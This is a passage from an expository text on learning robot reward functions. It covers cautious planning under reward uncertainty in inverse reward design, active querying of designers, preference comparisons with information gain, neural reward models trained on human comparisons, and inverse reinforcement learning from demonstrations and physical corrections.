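The average lava weight is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the shortcut, just as the literal robot would. A robot that plans for the worst candidate takes the detour.

A different prior could have had the same effect, because the expected-reward planner also prefers the detour once the average lava weight falls below −4. If the robot were 80% sure of the −10 candidate and split the remaining probability evenly between the other two, the average would be −7. Worst-case planning is a crude substitute for a prior belief that unfamiliar things tend to be harmful, because it ignores the probabilities and depends entirely on the range of candidates. Someone still has to decide how bad an unfamiliar thing could be. With candidate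 weights of −3, 0 and +3, for example, the shortcut's worst value is −7, and the cautious robot drives through the lava.

### What caution costs

The same planner also avoids the cell if it holds something good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. In the table, the detour saves 6 points if the cell is harmful, loses 4 if it is neutral and loses 14 if it is valuable. Weighted by the robot's own probabilities, the detour loses an average of 4 points per trip.

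In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off on 100 random grids of 64 cells each. Their robot learned from demonstrations instead of a written reward, but the planning problem was the same. It saw five demonstrations of five steps each, which covered at most 25 of the 64 cells. They compared planning for the average reward with maximising the *conditional value at risk*, which here means the average result over the worst 10% of candidate rewards. This is less cautious than planning for the single worst one. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy under the true reward scores 100.

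With a slow sampling method that approximates the posterior closely, caution raised the score over the worst tenth of candidates from 59.9 to 62.1 but lowered the average over all candidates from 112.1 to 107.7 (the average can exceed 100 because the true reward sets the scale). The score on the true reward hardly changed. With the paper's faster approximation, the worst-tenth score rose only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error, while the score on the true reward fell from 70.8 to 66.9.

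Caution helped most with the worst posterior, an older approximation so overconfident that its 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of cells. Planning with its average reward scored −22.2, worse than moving at random, while planning cautiously scored 36.7.

The policy that is best under the true reward scored −4.1 on the worst-tenth measure, because it does nothing to avoid cells that the demonstrations left uncertain. A robot that judged policies by that measure would reject the policy its owner would most want.

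### The worst route or the worst step

The appendix to "Inverse Reward Design" gives two versions of worst-case planning. Both start from a set of weight vectors $w_i$ sampled from the posterior. One version finds the worst candidate for the trajectory as a whole:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_i\ w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi)$$

The other finds the worst candidate separately at every time step and adds up the results:

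$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \sum_{s_t \in \xi}\ \min_i\ w_i^{\top}\phi(s_t)$$

The whole-route and per-step rules agree when there is a single lava cell. They can differ when a route crosses one lava cell and one ice cell. Suppose one candidate reward function gives lava −10 and ice 0, and the other reverses these values. The whole-route rule scores the route −10, while the per-step rule scores it −20, even though neither candidate penalizes both terrains.

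The per-step rule is more pessimistic but easier to plan with. The minimum for each cell is a number, so these minimums form an ordinary reward function that a standard planner can maximise. The whole-route minimum can't be split up this way, so it needs a different method based on linear programming. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also builds caution into every step, by applying a risk measure over the posterior to the future reward.

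When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two rules in Lavaland, the per-step rule was substantially more robust, and this choice mattered more than any other they tested in the planner. They suspect sampling is the reason. If one candidate in ten makes lava very bad and, independently, one in ten makes ice very bad, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including a candidate that penalises lava, and the same chance for ice. It has only an 18% chance of including one that penalises both, which the whole-route rule needs to account for the full danger. If this explanation is right, part of the per-step rule's advantage comes from compensating for a small sample, and it might shrink with better inference.

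### Worst compared with what?

Worst-case planning, unlike expected-reward planning, also depends on where each feature has its zero. If an engineer subtracts 1 from every route's lava count, the shortcut has 0 and the detour has −1. The gap between the routes is the same as before under each candidate. But the shortcut is now worth −4 whatever the lava weight is, while the detour is worth −18 if the weight is +10, so the cautious robot drives into the lava.

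Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this can happen with any two options. If the features of one are all zero, the robot picks that option unless the other is better under every sampled candidate. Since the zero point is usually arbitrary, they subtract a reference value $c_i$ from each candidate's score before taking the minimum:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\ \min_i\ \big(w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi) - c_i\big)$$

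They tried three reference values. The last column below shows which of our two routes the robot would take with each.

| Reference value | What the robot tends to do | Route |
|---|---|---|
| The reward of the starting state | Stay where it is when the candidates disagree strongly | Detour |
| The reward of the behaviour the proxy produced in training | Look for a route with similar features to those in training | Detour |
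| $\log\int \exp(w_i^{\top}\phi(\xi))\,d\xi$, a summary of all the routes on the new map | Choose a route that compares well with the alternatives under every candidate | Shortcut |

The last rule sends the robot through the lava because it also counts missed opportunities. The detour falls 14 points short of the best route if the lava weight is +10, while the shortcut falls only 6 points short if the weight is −10. Without the +10 candidate, the robot would take the detour.

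Using training behaviour as the reference worked best in the Lavaland comparison. The researchers attribute this to the similarity of the two maps, since a robot could usually find a route on the test map much like the ones in training. They expect the right choice of reference to depend on the situation. In a place that looks nothing like its training map, a robot would have no such route.

### Asking the designer to choose

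An answer from Alice could separate the lava from the pot of gold, which no amount of caution can do. If the robot learned the lava weight before setting off, it would take the detour when the weight is −10 and the shortcut otherwise, for an average of (−8 − 4 + 6)/3 = −2. Without the answer, its best average is −4. Asking is therefore worth up to 2 points, even to a robot that doesn't mind risk. (A similar calculation can give a robot a reason to let a person switch it off.)

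*Active Inverse Reward Design*, by Mindermann and colleagues, turns reward design into a series of small choices. Their example is a program that buys plane tickets. Alice would pay 3 dollars to avoid an overnight flight, but she forgot to include this in the reward and didn't notice because the program picked the right ticket from the flights she tested it on. Plain IRD learns only that her favourite flight is the best of the test flights. The active version shows her two rewards that both ignore stopovers. With one, the program would buy a 6-dollar overnight flight, and with the other, an 8-dollar daytime flight. She wants neither, but choosing the second shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

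Comparisons between inferior options can reveal a lot about what a person prefers. Suppose Alice never makes mistakes and there are ten possible proxies. A question about which is best has only ten possible answers, but asking her to compare them in pairs can eventually reveal her whole ranking, which is one of more than 3.6 million.

A query can be a short list of complete rewards, or it can ask Alice to set one or a few weights while the others stay fixed, perhaps with sliders. After each answer, the program makes the usual IRD update, except that the costly denominator now runs only over the rewards in the query. The program picks the query with the highest expected *information gain*:

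$$\mathcal H\big[\tilde w \mid \text{query}\big] \;-\; \mathbb E_{r^*}\,\mathcal H\big[\tilde w \mid \text{query},\, r^*\big]$$

$\mathcal H$ is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is, and $\tilde w$ is Alice's answer. The first term is large when the program can't predict her answer. The second is large when even someone who knew her true reward couldn't predict it, as with two options she likes equally. Subtracting the second term steers the program away from questions whose answers would be mostly noise.

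Mindermann and colleagues tested this with a simulated designer that answered 20 queries about one training environment. They measured regret in 100 new environments. One task was to choose among 100 flights with 20 features each. In the other, called Chilly World, the robot moved around a ten-by-ten grid with 20 objects, approaching the "hot" ones and avoiding the "cold" ones. Large queries gave lower regret at first, but small ones, even when picked at random, overtook full IRD after as few as five answers. Choosing queries by information gain improved the results further. The robot planned with the average of its posterior, so the improvement came from better information rather than caution.

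The simulated designer made exactly the kind and amount of error that the inference assumed, which is the most favourable case for the method. The method also can't solve the lava problem, because Alice's answers still depend only on behaviour in a training environment without lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the program also design the environments.

### One reward for each map

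Independent reward design, as Ratner and colleagues call the practice of writing a separate reward for each map, can cover features that never appear together. The posterior has one factor for each map:

$$P(w^* = w \mid \tilde w_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \;\propto\; P(w)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde w_i \mid w, \tilde M_i)$$

Each factor is an IRD likelihood for one proxy on its own map. If one map has grass and another has lava, Alice can leave lava out of the grass map's reward and grass out of the lava map's reward. These omissions are harmless because the robot evaluates each proxy only on the map she wrote it for.

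In Ratner and colleagues' main grid study, the average rating for ease of use rose from 2.35 to 5.49 when people wrote a separate reward for each map. The savings in time and regret depended on the maps. Across follow-up studies that varied the difficulty and number of maps, separate rewards took 25.7% less time, about half the saving in the main studies, and led to 43.6% less regret. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, since each additional map requires another reward. Regret was lower for all four numbers of maps.

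The robot-arm study involved only four weights, a manageable number of trade-offs for each map. The method also relies on the designer to choose the maps, and she may not think to include lava.

### Searching for maps that expose a mistake

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, by He and Dragan, the computer chooses the environments, proposing a new one after each reward the designer writes. She can write one reward for all the environments so far or a separate one for the new environment. In either case, the computer makes an IRD update and looks for the environment that should reduce its uncertainty the most.

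This search for informative environments also tends to find ones where the current reward fails. If plausible rewards lead to different behaviour in an environment, the current reward is likely to go wrong there, and the designer's correction will rule out many candidates. The computer looks only one proposal ahead. To save time, it also assumes that the designer's next answer will be exactly the true reward.

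In the driving simulator, 500 sampled rewards and 64 candidate environments make 32,000 planning problems for each proposal. Solving them in batches took He and Dragan four minutes, while solving them one at a time would have taken about three and a half hours. The 64 candidates are a random sample of the 274,000 environments available for development.

With simulated designers, rewards inferred this way had lower regret than rewards inferred from random environments or from the most crowded ones. They also did better than the designer's latest proxy taken literally. This test was somewhat harder than the one for Active IRD because the simulated designer's noise, as measured by $\beta$, was at least ten times the level assumed for inference.

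In the study with robotics experts, some of the proposed situations that the experts rated as the worst failures involved none of the seven kinds of fault that the researchers counted, for instance because the car narrowly avoided hitting something. A search for only those faults would have missed these situations. The study's method can still find only situations that the simulator can produce, so Alice would learn about lava only if someone had put it into the simulator. He and Dragan warn that the robot can still fail in unanticipated ways after deployment if the world differs drastically from the development environments.

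### Newer ways of asking

Choosing good questions requires an accurate estimate of uncertainty, which has been hard to get outside small grids. Bajgar and colleagues make this feasible in larger settings. They learn a distribution over the long-run value of each action, then use it to calculate a distribution over rewards without repeated planning. Their program chooses a starting point and asks an expert to demonstrate from there. On the grids, it learned almost as fast as the slow sampling method, while the overconfident older approximation stopped improving after ten queries. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, it did substantially better than asking at random. The researchers also train on raw images from two Atari games, but do not test question-asking there.

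*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents a method for learning a reward without a simulator. Language models discuss the task and write a small set of features in code, with a plausible range for each. The method then generates "imagined trajectories", lists of feature totals drawn from those ranges, and learns from judgments of which of two is better. The two differ in at most two features, to keep the comparison easy, and the method picks pairs that the remaining candidate rewards rank differently. A question about lava would not need a map containing lava, as long as one of the features measured it.

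The researchers measured how closely each learned reward's ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. In an insulin-dosing task where the true reward gave priority to health risks, a language model that wrote the reward directly from a realistic description scored 0.27, while the new method scored 0.85 with the same description. A much more detailed description did not help the direct approach, which scored 0.21. In a traffic task, for one of the two true rewards, the new method did worse than direct prompting.

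All the answers in these experiments came from a known reward function or a language model. An imagined trajectory may be physically impossible, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge such trajectories sensibly.

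## Learning a reward from comparisons of behaviour

Inverse reward design needs someone who can write a reward. Most people who might live with a robot can't do that, but they can watch it carry a cup across a table in two ways and pick the one they like better. A robot can infer a reward from enough of these choices.

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, asked people to compare trajectories because some behaviour is hard to demonstrate, such as moving an arm with many joints or driving aggressively, and because people struggle to put a number on how good a trajectory is. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found in their experiments that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. However, a choice between two options carries at most one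 bit of information, so the robot has to ask many questions or choose them well.

### What one answer reveals

With only two options, the formula for noisily rational choice becomes

$$P(A \succ B \mid r) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\xi_A)\big)}{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\xi_A)\big) + \exp\big(\beta\, r(\xi_B)\big)}$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the person prefers trajectory A. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one player beats the other.

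Suppose a robot arm carries coffee past a laptop and a person. It measures two features, its clearance from the laptop and its clearance from the person. Trajectory A has features (2, 0) and trajectory B has (0, 1). The robot considers two sets of weights equally likely, and $\beta$ is 1. The person picks B.

| Candidate weights | A is worth | B is worth | Chance of picking B | Belief after the answer |
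|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): only the laptop matters | 2 | 0 | 12% | 14% |
| (0, 1): only the person matters | 0 | 1 | 73% | 86% |

The last column is each chance divided by the sum of the two, so the second candidate rises from 50% to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.12), or about 86%. If she had picked A, the first candidate would have risen only to 77%, because someone who cares only about the person would still pick A 27% of the time. The options differ by only 1 point for her.

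Only the difference between the two total rewards matters, so an answer can't show which moment of a trajectory produced the reward. An answer also gives no evidence about a feature that is the same in both trajectories. If both routes pass equally close to a cat, the robot learns nothing about the cat, just as Alice's reward for a map without lava is no evidence about lava. So what the robot learns depends heavily on which pairs of trajectories it shows.

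### Choosing the pair

Sadigh and colleagues had the computer choose the questions. They worked with a driving simulator that later studies also used. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) describes a typical question, in which a red car with a human driver moves from the right lane into the middle one. The user sees two possible trajectories for a blue robot car nearby and picks the one she prefers.

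The computer constructed each pair of trajectories from scratch, subject to the physics of the car, and looked for the comparison whose answer should rule out the largest volume of candidate weights. In simulation, this found the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions actively or didn't construct new trajectories. The researchers then tested the method with people.

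Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal can choose questions that are too hard for the user to answer. Suppose the user's preferred speed for a robot could be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. To cut the range in half, the robot asks whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1, but she can't tell the two apart.

With two options, the rule amounts to maximising $1 - p_A^2 - p_B^2$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the robot's probabilities for the two answers, averaged over its candidate rewards. The score is highest when both answers are equally likely. A pair of identical trajectories therefore gets the top score, even though the robot would learn nothing from the answer. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that the rule had worked in practice only because the search usually stopped at a local maximum instead of finding such a pair.

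They replaced it with information gain, which Mindermann and colleagues used to choose between written rewards. The coffee example shows how the two rules differ.

| Question | Volume-removal score | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.49 | 0.30 bits |
| The same trajectory twice | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| A pair that each candidate would settle with certainty, in opposite ways | 0.50 | 1 bit |

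Information gain favours questions whose answers are hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to give. It takes about as much computation as volume removal. It also provides a stopping rule. If each question carries a penalty, such as for the user's time, the robot stops when the penalty for even the best remaining question exceeds the information it would gain.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) tested both rules with real users on two simulated tasks and on a physical Fetch robot. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each rule. Information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers, especially among the early questions.

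The robot must still run a separate search to choose each question, which can keep a person waiting. Stanford AI Lab's *batch active preference learning* addresses this by having the robot generate several questions at once.

### From features to neural networks

These methods mostly learned weights for a short list of features. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents on Atari games without hand-made features and on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. They replaced the weighted sum with a *reward model*, a neural network that takes in what the agent observes and does and predicts a reward at each moment. Three processes run side by side:

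1. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward.
2. The program takes clips of one to two seconds from this behaviour and shows a person two at a time. She picks one, marks them as equal or skips the pair because she can't compare them.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers so far.

To score a clip, the program adds up the predicted rewards, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts two scores into a probability $\hat P$. Training then minimises

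$$-\sum \Big[\mu_1 \log \hat P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1)\Big]$$

The sum runs over the pairs of clips $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ that the person has compared. If she prefers the first clip, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. If she judges them equal, both are one half. The loss is large when the model assigned a low probability to the answer she chose.

The researchers also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. Under the plain formula with $\beta = 1$, a person would pick a clip that is 10 points worse only about once in 22,000 times, so a single careless answer could distort the model badly. With the assumption, the modelled chance of a wrong answer is at least 5%, however large the gap between the clips.

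| Task | Human answers per task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 | Typically a little less effective than the same number of error-free answers, which nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 | Substantial learning on most games, though often short of training on the game's score |
| Backflips by a one-legged simulated robot | 900 | Consistent backflips after less than an hour of answering |
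| A simulated running robot on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour |
| Keeping level with other cars in the game Enduro | About 1,300 | Almost exactly level for much of the time |

For most tasks in the first two groups, contractors answered the questions after reading one or two sentences about the task, taking three to five seconds per question. Christiano and colleagues compared their answers with error-free ones that a program calculated from the true reward. On the robotics tasks, a human answer was usually somewhere between half as useful and just as useful as a calculated one.

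Human comparisons sometimes produced a better agent than the official reward did. In Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom gets any points to learn from. The contractors favoured any progress towards passing, which gave the agent more to learn from, and it outperformed a comparable agent trained on the score. In Q*bert, however, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

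These results showed that the method could work at a reasonable cost. Five hours of answers would have cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. The evidence on human answers is weaker than the number of tasks suggests, because each result comes from a single training run. The researchers also answered the questions themselves for two of the robotics tasks and all three new behaviours. None of the experiments used a physical robot.

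The timing of the questions also matters. When the researchers collected all the answers at the start of training, the reward model learned only from the clumsy behaviour of an untrained agent. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to very long rallies. Asking questions throughout training lets people judge the new behaviour that the reward model has encouraged.

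*PEBBLE* (2021) made two changes to get more out of each answer. First, the agent begins by exploring without a task, rewarded for variety, so that even the earliest questions show distinct behaviours. An untrained agent moves at random, and a choice between two random movements is not very informative. Second, whenever new answers change the reward model, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards for everything the agent has already done, so the agent can keep learning from old experience.

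Both methods need a model of how people make mistakes. According to *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, ignoring the type and degree of a teacher's irrationality can lead to poor inferences about her preferences.

### Recovering the uncertainty

A robot with a few feature weights can keep a posterior over them and use it to calculate information gain, but a single trained neural network gives only one estimate of the reward. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks on different samples of the answers and asked people to compare the pairs of behaviours on which the networks' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

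Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, keep a posterior over the network's weights. A table of how the uncertainties about 5,000 weights relate to one another would have 25 million entries, so they let the weights vary in only 200 directions, which reduces the table to 40,000 entries. They usually find these directions by observing how the weights change during a short training run. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements, updates the posterior without reprocessing earlier answers.

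They tested this on 12 simulated tasks, including running, twirling a pen and navigating mazes. Each task had 60 questions, which a program answered using the true reward. Overall, their method predicted unseen answers at least as well as four alternatives, and it ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. It also did well on recordings from real robots, where the comparisons came from labels of success and failure.

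The main practical benefits so far are speed and fewer questions. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the methods performed similarly, matching or falling slightly below policies trained on the true reward. None of the methods predicted answers from a crowd of human annotators well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to disagreement among the annotators, since their filter assumes that all the answers come from one person with one set of preferences.

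### Asking about what the demonstrations missed

A robot can also start from demonstrations and use comparisons to fill the gaps. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) used demonstrations to form a rough prior over rewards, which made the later questions considerably more efficient in simulation. But this kind of prior can be partly wrong, because someone who carefully guides a robot arm around a laptop may ignore how close it comes to people. The robot then has to use its first questions to correct what it wrongly inferred about that distance.

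Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try to prevent this by sorting the features before the robot asks any questions. They use an earlier method of theirs to detect which features the robot learned poorly from the demonstrations, and a language model to judge which are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-learned features, discards its beliefs about the poorly learned ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Most of its uncertainty is then about the poorly learned features, so when it selects pairs by information gain, it automatically picks pairs that differ in those features.

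The robot can also explain its question by telling the user which feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the person, and asking her to focus on that. It then updates its beliefs assuming that only this feature influenced her answer.

Merker and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, in which a robot arm carried a utensil near a stove or coffee near a laptop. A program supplied both the flawed demonstrations and the answers. The researchers varied which one or two features the demonstrations neglected, for a total of 20 combinations. On average, the corrected prior beat standard active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in one of the stove combinations.

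In simulation, when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, explanations improved performance at first, but it later declined. A person who looks only at the distance to herself can teach the robot that this distance matters, but not how to trade it off against the distance to the laptop.

Twelve people then took part in a user study with simulated clips of the coffee task. Each answered ten questions on each of two tasks under four conditions, with and without the corrected prior and with and without explanations. Both additions improved the learned reward, and using both worked best. Explanations also lowered participants' workload ratings from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

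The study did not test the whole system, because the researchers gave the program the correct sorting of features and told participants which four things to care about. Participants didn't rank the conditions with explanations significantly higher, and one participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, the same trade-off that caused trouble in the simulations.

The researchers did all the learning in simulation. They kept the questions there because trying out arbitrary trajectories on a real arm is unsafe. They then had a Franka arm carry a knife through a kitchen along the trajectories that each learned reward ranked highest. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to a cat, the arm carried the knife substantially closer to the cat with standard active learning than with the corrected prior.

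### More than one answer per pair

Another way to reduce the number of questions is to learn more from each one. In a driving study, *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) added questions about which feature mattered to a person's choice between two trajectories. This produced rewards significantly closer to people's preferences than comparisons alone did. Participants could refer only to features the robot already had.

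Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people name the criteria for comparing a robot's attempts themselves. In one task, the robot has to move toast from a tray to a plate with a spatula. If the robot grips the toast with its fingers in one attempt and drops it from the spatula in another, it is hard to say which attempt is better overall. But a person can easily say that the second was more hygienic and the first more careful.

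The annotator watches two full attempts, describes each criterion in her own words and picks the better attempt on each criterion. A single reward model takes a video and a criterion as input, so it can treat "speed" and "fast" similarly. It learns from her choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to one criterion at a time.

The researchers keep the scores separate instead of combining them into one number. They train a policy to reproduce recorded behaviour given its scores, then run it with high scores as the targets. A user can change the targets later without retraining the policy. In one simulated task, the recordings showed fast placements on a left peg but only slow ones on a right peg, yet the policy learned to make fast placements on the right peg.

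Human annotators supplied the comparisons for four tasks on a physical Franka arm: putting a cube in a bowl, folding shorts, plating toast and setting a table. With 20 attempts per method on each task, the new method averaged 38 percentage points above the next best. The other methods included learning from a single overall preference and learning from success or failure alone.

Part of this advantage may come from the number of answers rather than their form. In the toast task, 295 pairs of attempts produced more than 1,477 answers under 41 labels. In simulation, Torne and colleagues also tested the single-preference method with as many answers as their new method received. On a task of rearranging objects, the single-preference method succeeded 79% of the time and the new method 84%, a difference within the margin of error. On the two peg tasks, however, the new method stayed well ahead.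 Collecting each answer was also about 50% faster with the new method, because the annotator had to watch each pair only once.

Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, ask annotators to explain their choices with reasons from a fixed list, such as safe clearance or a shorter path. Annotators answered 350 questions about an off-road navigation simulator, and the reward model learned to predict both their choices and reasons. The researchers added the learned reward to an ordinary task reward when training the robot's policy.

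They also tried a simpler remedy for the fact that comparisons don't show which moment earned the reward. They penalized large rewards and abrupt changes in reward from one step to the next, which discourages the network from assigning reward erratically along a trajectory. Three people then compared the resulting trajectories without knowing which policy had produced each one. The table shows the results for the higher of two weights on the learned reward.

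| What the reward model trained on | Reached the goal safely | Preferred by the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Choices and the smoothness penalty | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| All three | 73.3% | 80.0% |

Adding reasons to the choices greatly improved the raters' opinion, but the penalty improved it more and required no extra work from the annotators. With the lower weight, the raters scored the three improved versions within three points of each other.

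## Learning from demonstrations and physical corrections

In a comparison, the robot produces the behaviour and the person judges it. She can also demonstrate the task herself, or take hold of the robot's arm when the robot is going wrong. A demonstration or correction can give the robot more information than a choice between two clips, because she has chosen it from everything she could have done. But the robot has to guess what her alternatives were and which parts of her behaviour she intended.

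### What a demonstration leaves open

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, approached inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) through an easy case, in which the robot knows how the world works and what the person would do in every state, and she always acts optimally. They worked out which reward functions would make her policy the best one. In each state $s$, her action $\pi(s)$ must lead to a future at least as good as any other action $a$ would:

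$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\,V^{\pi}(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V^{\pi}(s')$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s')$ is the total reward she can expect from the next state $s'$ onwards if she follows her policy. The current state's reward doesn't appear because it is the same whatever she does next, as Oh shows in the lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Far too many rewards pass this test. If every state is worth zero, both sides are always zero and anything she does is optimal. The problem also arises with less extreme rewards, as in the garden. The gravel route takes 12 seconds, and the lawn route takes 7, of which 5 are on grass. If the owner takes the gravel, the robot can conclude only that the extra penalty for a second on grass is at least as large as the penalty for a second of travel. Grass penalties of 2 and 2,000 both fit. She might also be indifferent to the grass and take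 the longer path because she enjoys the walk.

One way to choose, which Martin describes in lecture notes on the method, is to pick the reward under which her action beats the second-best action by the widest margin. The margin grows with the size of the weights, so they need a cap. If both are capped at 10 points in either direction, the owner earns 10 points for every second of walking and loses 10 for every second on grass, though nothing she did supports this reward over the others.

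Cao, Cohen and Szpruch confirm that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't identify the reward. They also show that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity when the demonstrator's choices include some randomness. A second garden, where crossing the lawn saves twenty seconds, would help distinguish an owner who mildly dislikes grass from one who likes long walks.

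### Matching feature counts

A robot can sometimes do as well as a human demonstrator without knowing her reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same average feature totals earn the same average reward, whatever the weights. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this to get close to an expert's performance under the expert's unknown reward, even though their algorithm may never recover that reward.

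However, many different policies can have the same average totals. Suppose the garden has two identical gravel paths, and over ten days the owner takes gravel seven times and the lawn three times. She averages 10.5 seconds of travel and 1.5 seconds on grass per trip. A robot matches these averages if it takes gravel 70% of the time, however it divides those trips between the two paths.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose from the distributions that match the demonstrated feature totals the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads probability most evenly. In the garden, this gives each gravel path 35% and the lawn 30%. Splitting the gravel paths' 70% unevenly would imply a preference between them that the feature totals don't support.

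When each action has a certain outcome, the maximum-entropy distribution always has the form

$$P(\xi \mid w) = \frac{\exp\big(w^{\top}\phi(\xi)\big)}{Z(w)}$$

This is noisily rational choice again, with $\beta$ absorbed into the weights. To find the weights, the program predicts how the person would behave under its current guess and then adjusts the guess in the direction

$$\tilde\phi - \mathbb E_{\xi \sim P(\cdot \mid w)}\big[\phi(\xi)\big]$$

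which is her average feature totals minus the predicted ones. If all the weights start at zero, the robot expects the owner to take each of the three routes a third of the time, for an average of 10.33 seconds of travel and 1.67 on grass. She actually travels for slightly longer and spends slightly less time on grass, so the program raises the travel weight and lowers the grass weight until the averages agree.

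The method now rules out the all-zero reward because that reward predicts the wrong averages. It determines a single distribution over routes, but it may not determine the weights uniquely. In this garden, only the difference between the two weights affects the choice, so +0.015 for travel and −0.015 for grass predict the same behaviour as −0.20 and −0.23.

The number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them. Their program works backwards from the end to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to find how often the person would visit each place. They tested it on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. Given the start and destination of a trip it had not seen, the program predicted a route that shared, on average, 78.8%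 of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route.

Another method, which applied noisy choice separately at every junction, came closer with 77.3%. Its weakness is that the layout of the junctions affects the probabilities. If three routes are equally good but two share their first turn, it gives those two 25% each and the third 50%, whereas the maximum-entropy method gives each a third. The taxi results are good evidence that the maximum-entropy method predicts behaviour, but it is harder to show that a robot acting on the learned reward would do what the drivers want.

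### From a push to new weights

Demonstrating a whole task is a lot of work if the robot gets most of it right. Someone sitting next to a robot arm is more likely to push it when it carries her coffee too high. Under the usual control method, called impedance control, the arm behaves like a spring around its planned path, so it gives way when she pushes and returns to the plan when she lets go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, give a full account of an alternative that they first published in 2017, in which the robot treats the push as evidence that its objective is wrong. It repeats four steps throughout the task:

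1. Plan the best trajectory $\xi_R$ under the current weights and follow it, giving way to any push.
2. Turn the push into the trajectory $\xi_H$ that the person seems to want. The robot bends its plan at the point of contact and lets the bend fade out smoothly on both sides, keeping the start and end fixed.
3. Compare the features of the two trajectories and update the weights.
4. Plan the whole trajectory again.

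The update in the third step is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \alpha\,\big(\phi(\xi_H) - \phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. As in the maximum-entropy method, the weights move by the difference between what the person showed and what the robot would have done. The robot could simply adopt the bent trajectory, but learning a reward lets it apply the lesson elsewhere. If she pushes the cup closer to one table, it will also carry the cup closer to the next.

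Losey and colleagues model the person as noisily rational, with a penalty for the effort of pushing. The rule is fast because the robot keeps only its best estimate of the weights and never acts in order to learn more. Without a posterior over the weights, it cannot use its uncertainty to plan cautiously or choose questions.

A push is also imprecise. Suppose the robot measures how close the cup is to the table and how upright it is, with weights of 0 and 1. The person pushes the arm down, which raises closeness by 0.4, but she also tips the cup, which lowers uprightness by 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the new weights are 0.2 and 0.9. The robot now gives some weight to staying close to the table, but it also gives slightly less weight to keeping the cup upright so the coffee doesn't spill.

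To prevent this, a later version updates only the weight of the feature that changed the most, which gives weights of 0.2 and 1. In a simulation where the person tended to pull the cup towards herself by accident, she corrected the robot for an average of 3.56 time steps with this rule, compared with 5.24 when every push updated all the weights.

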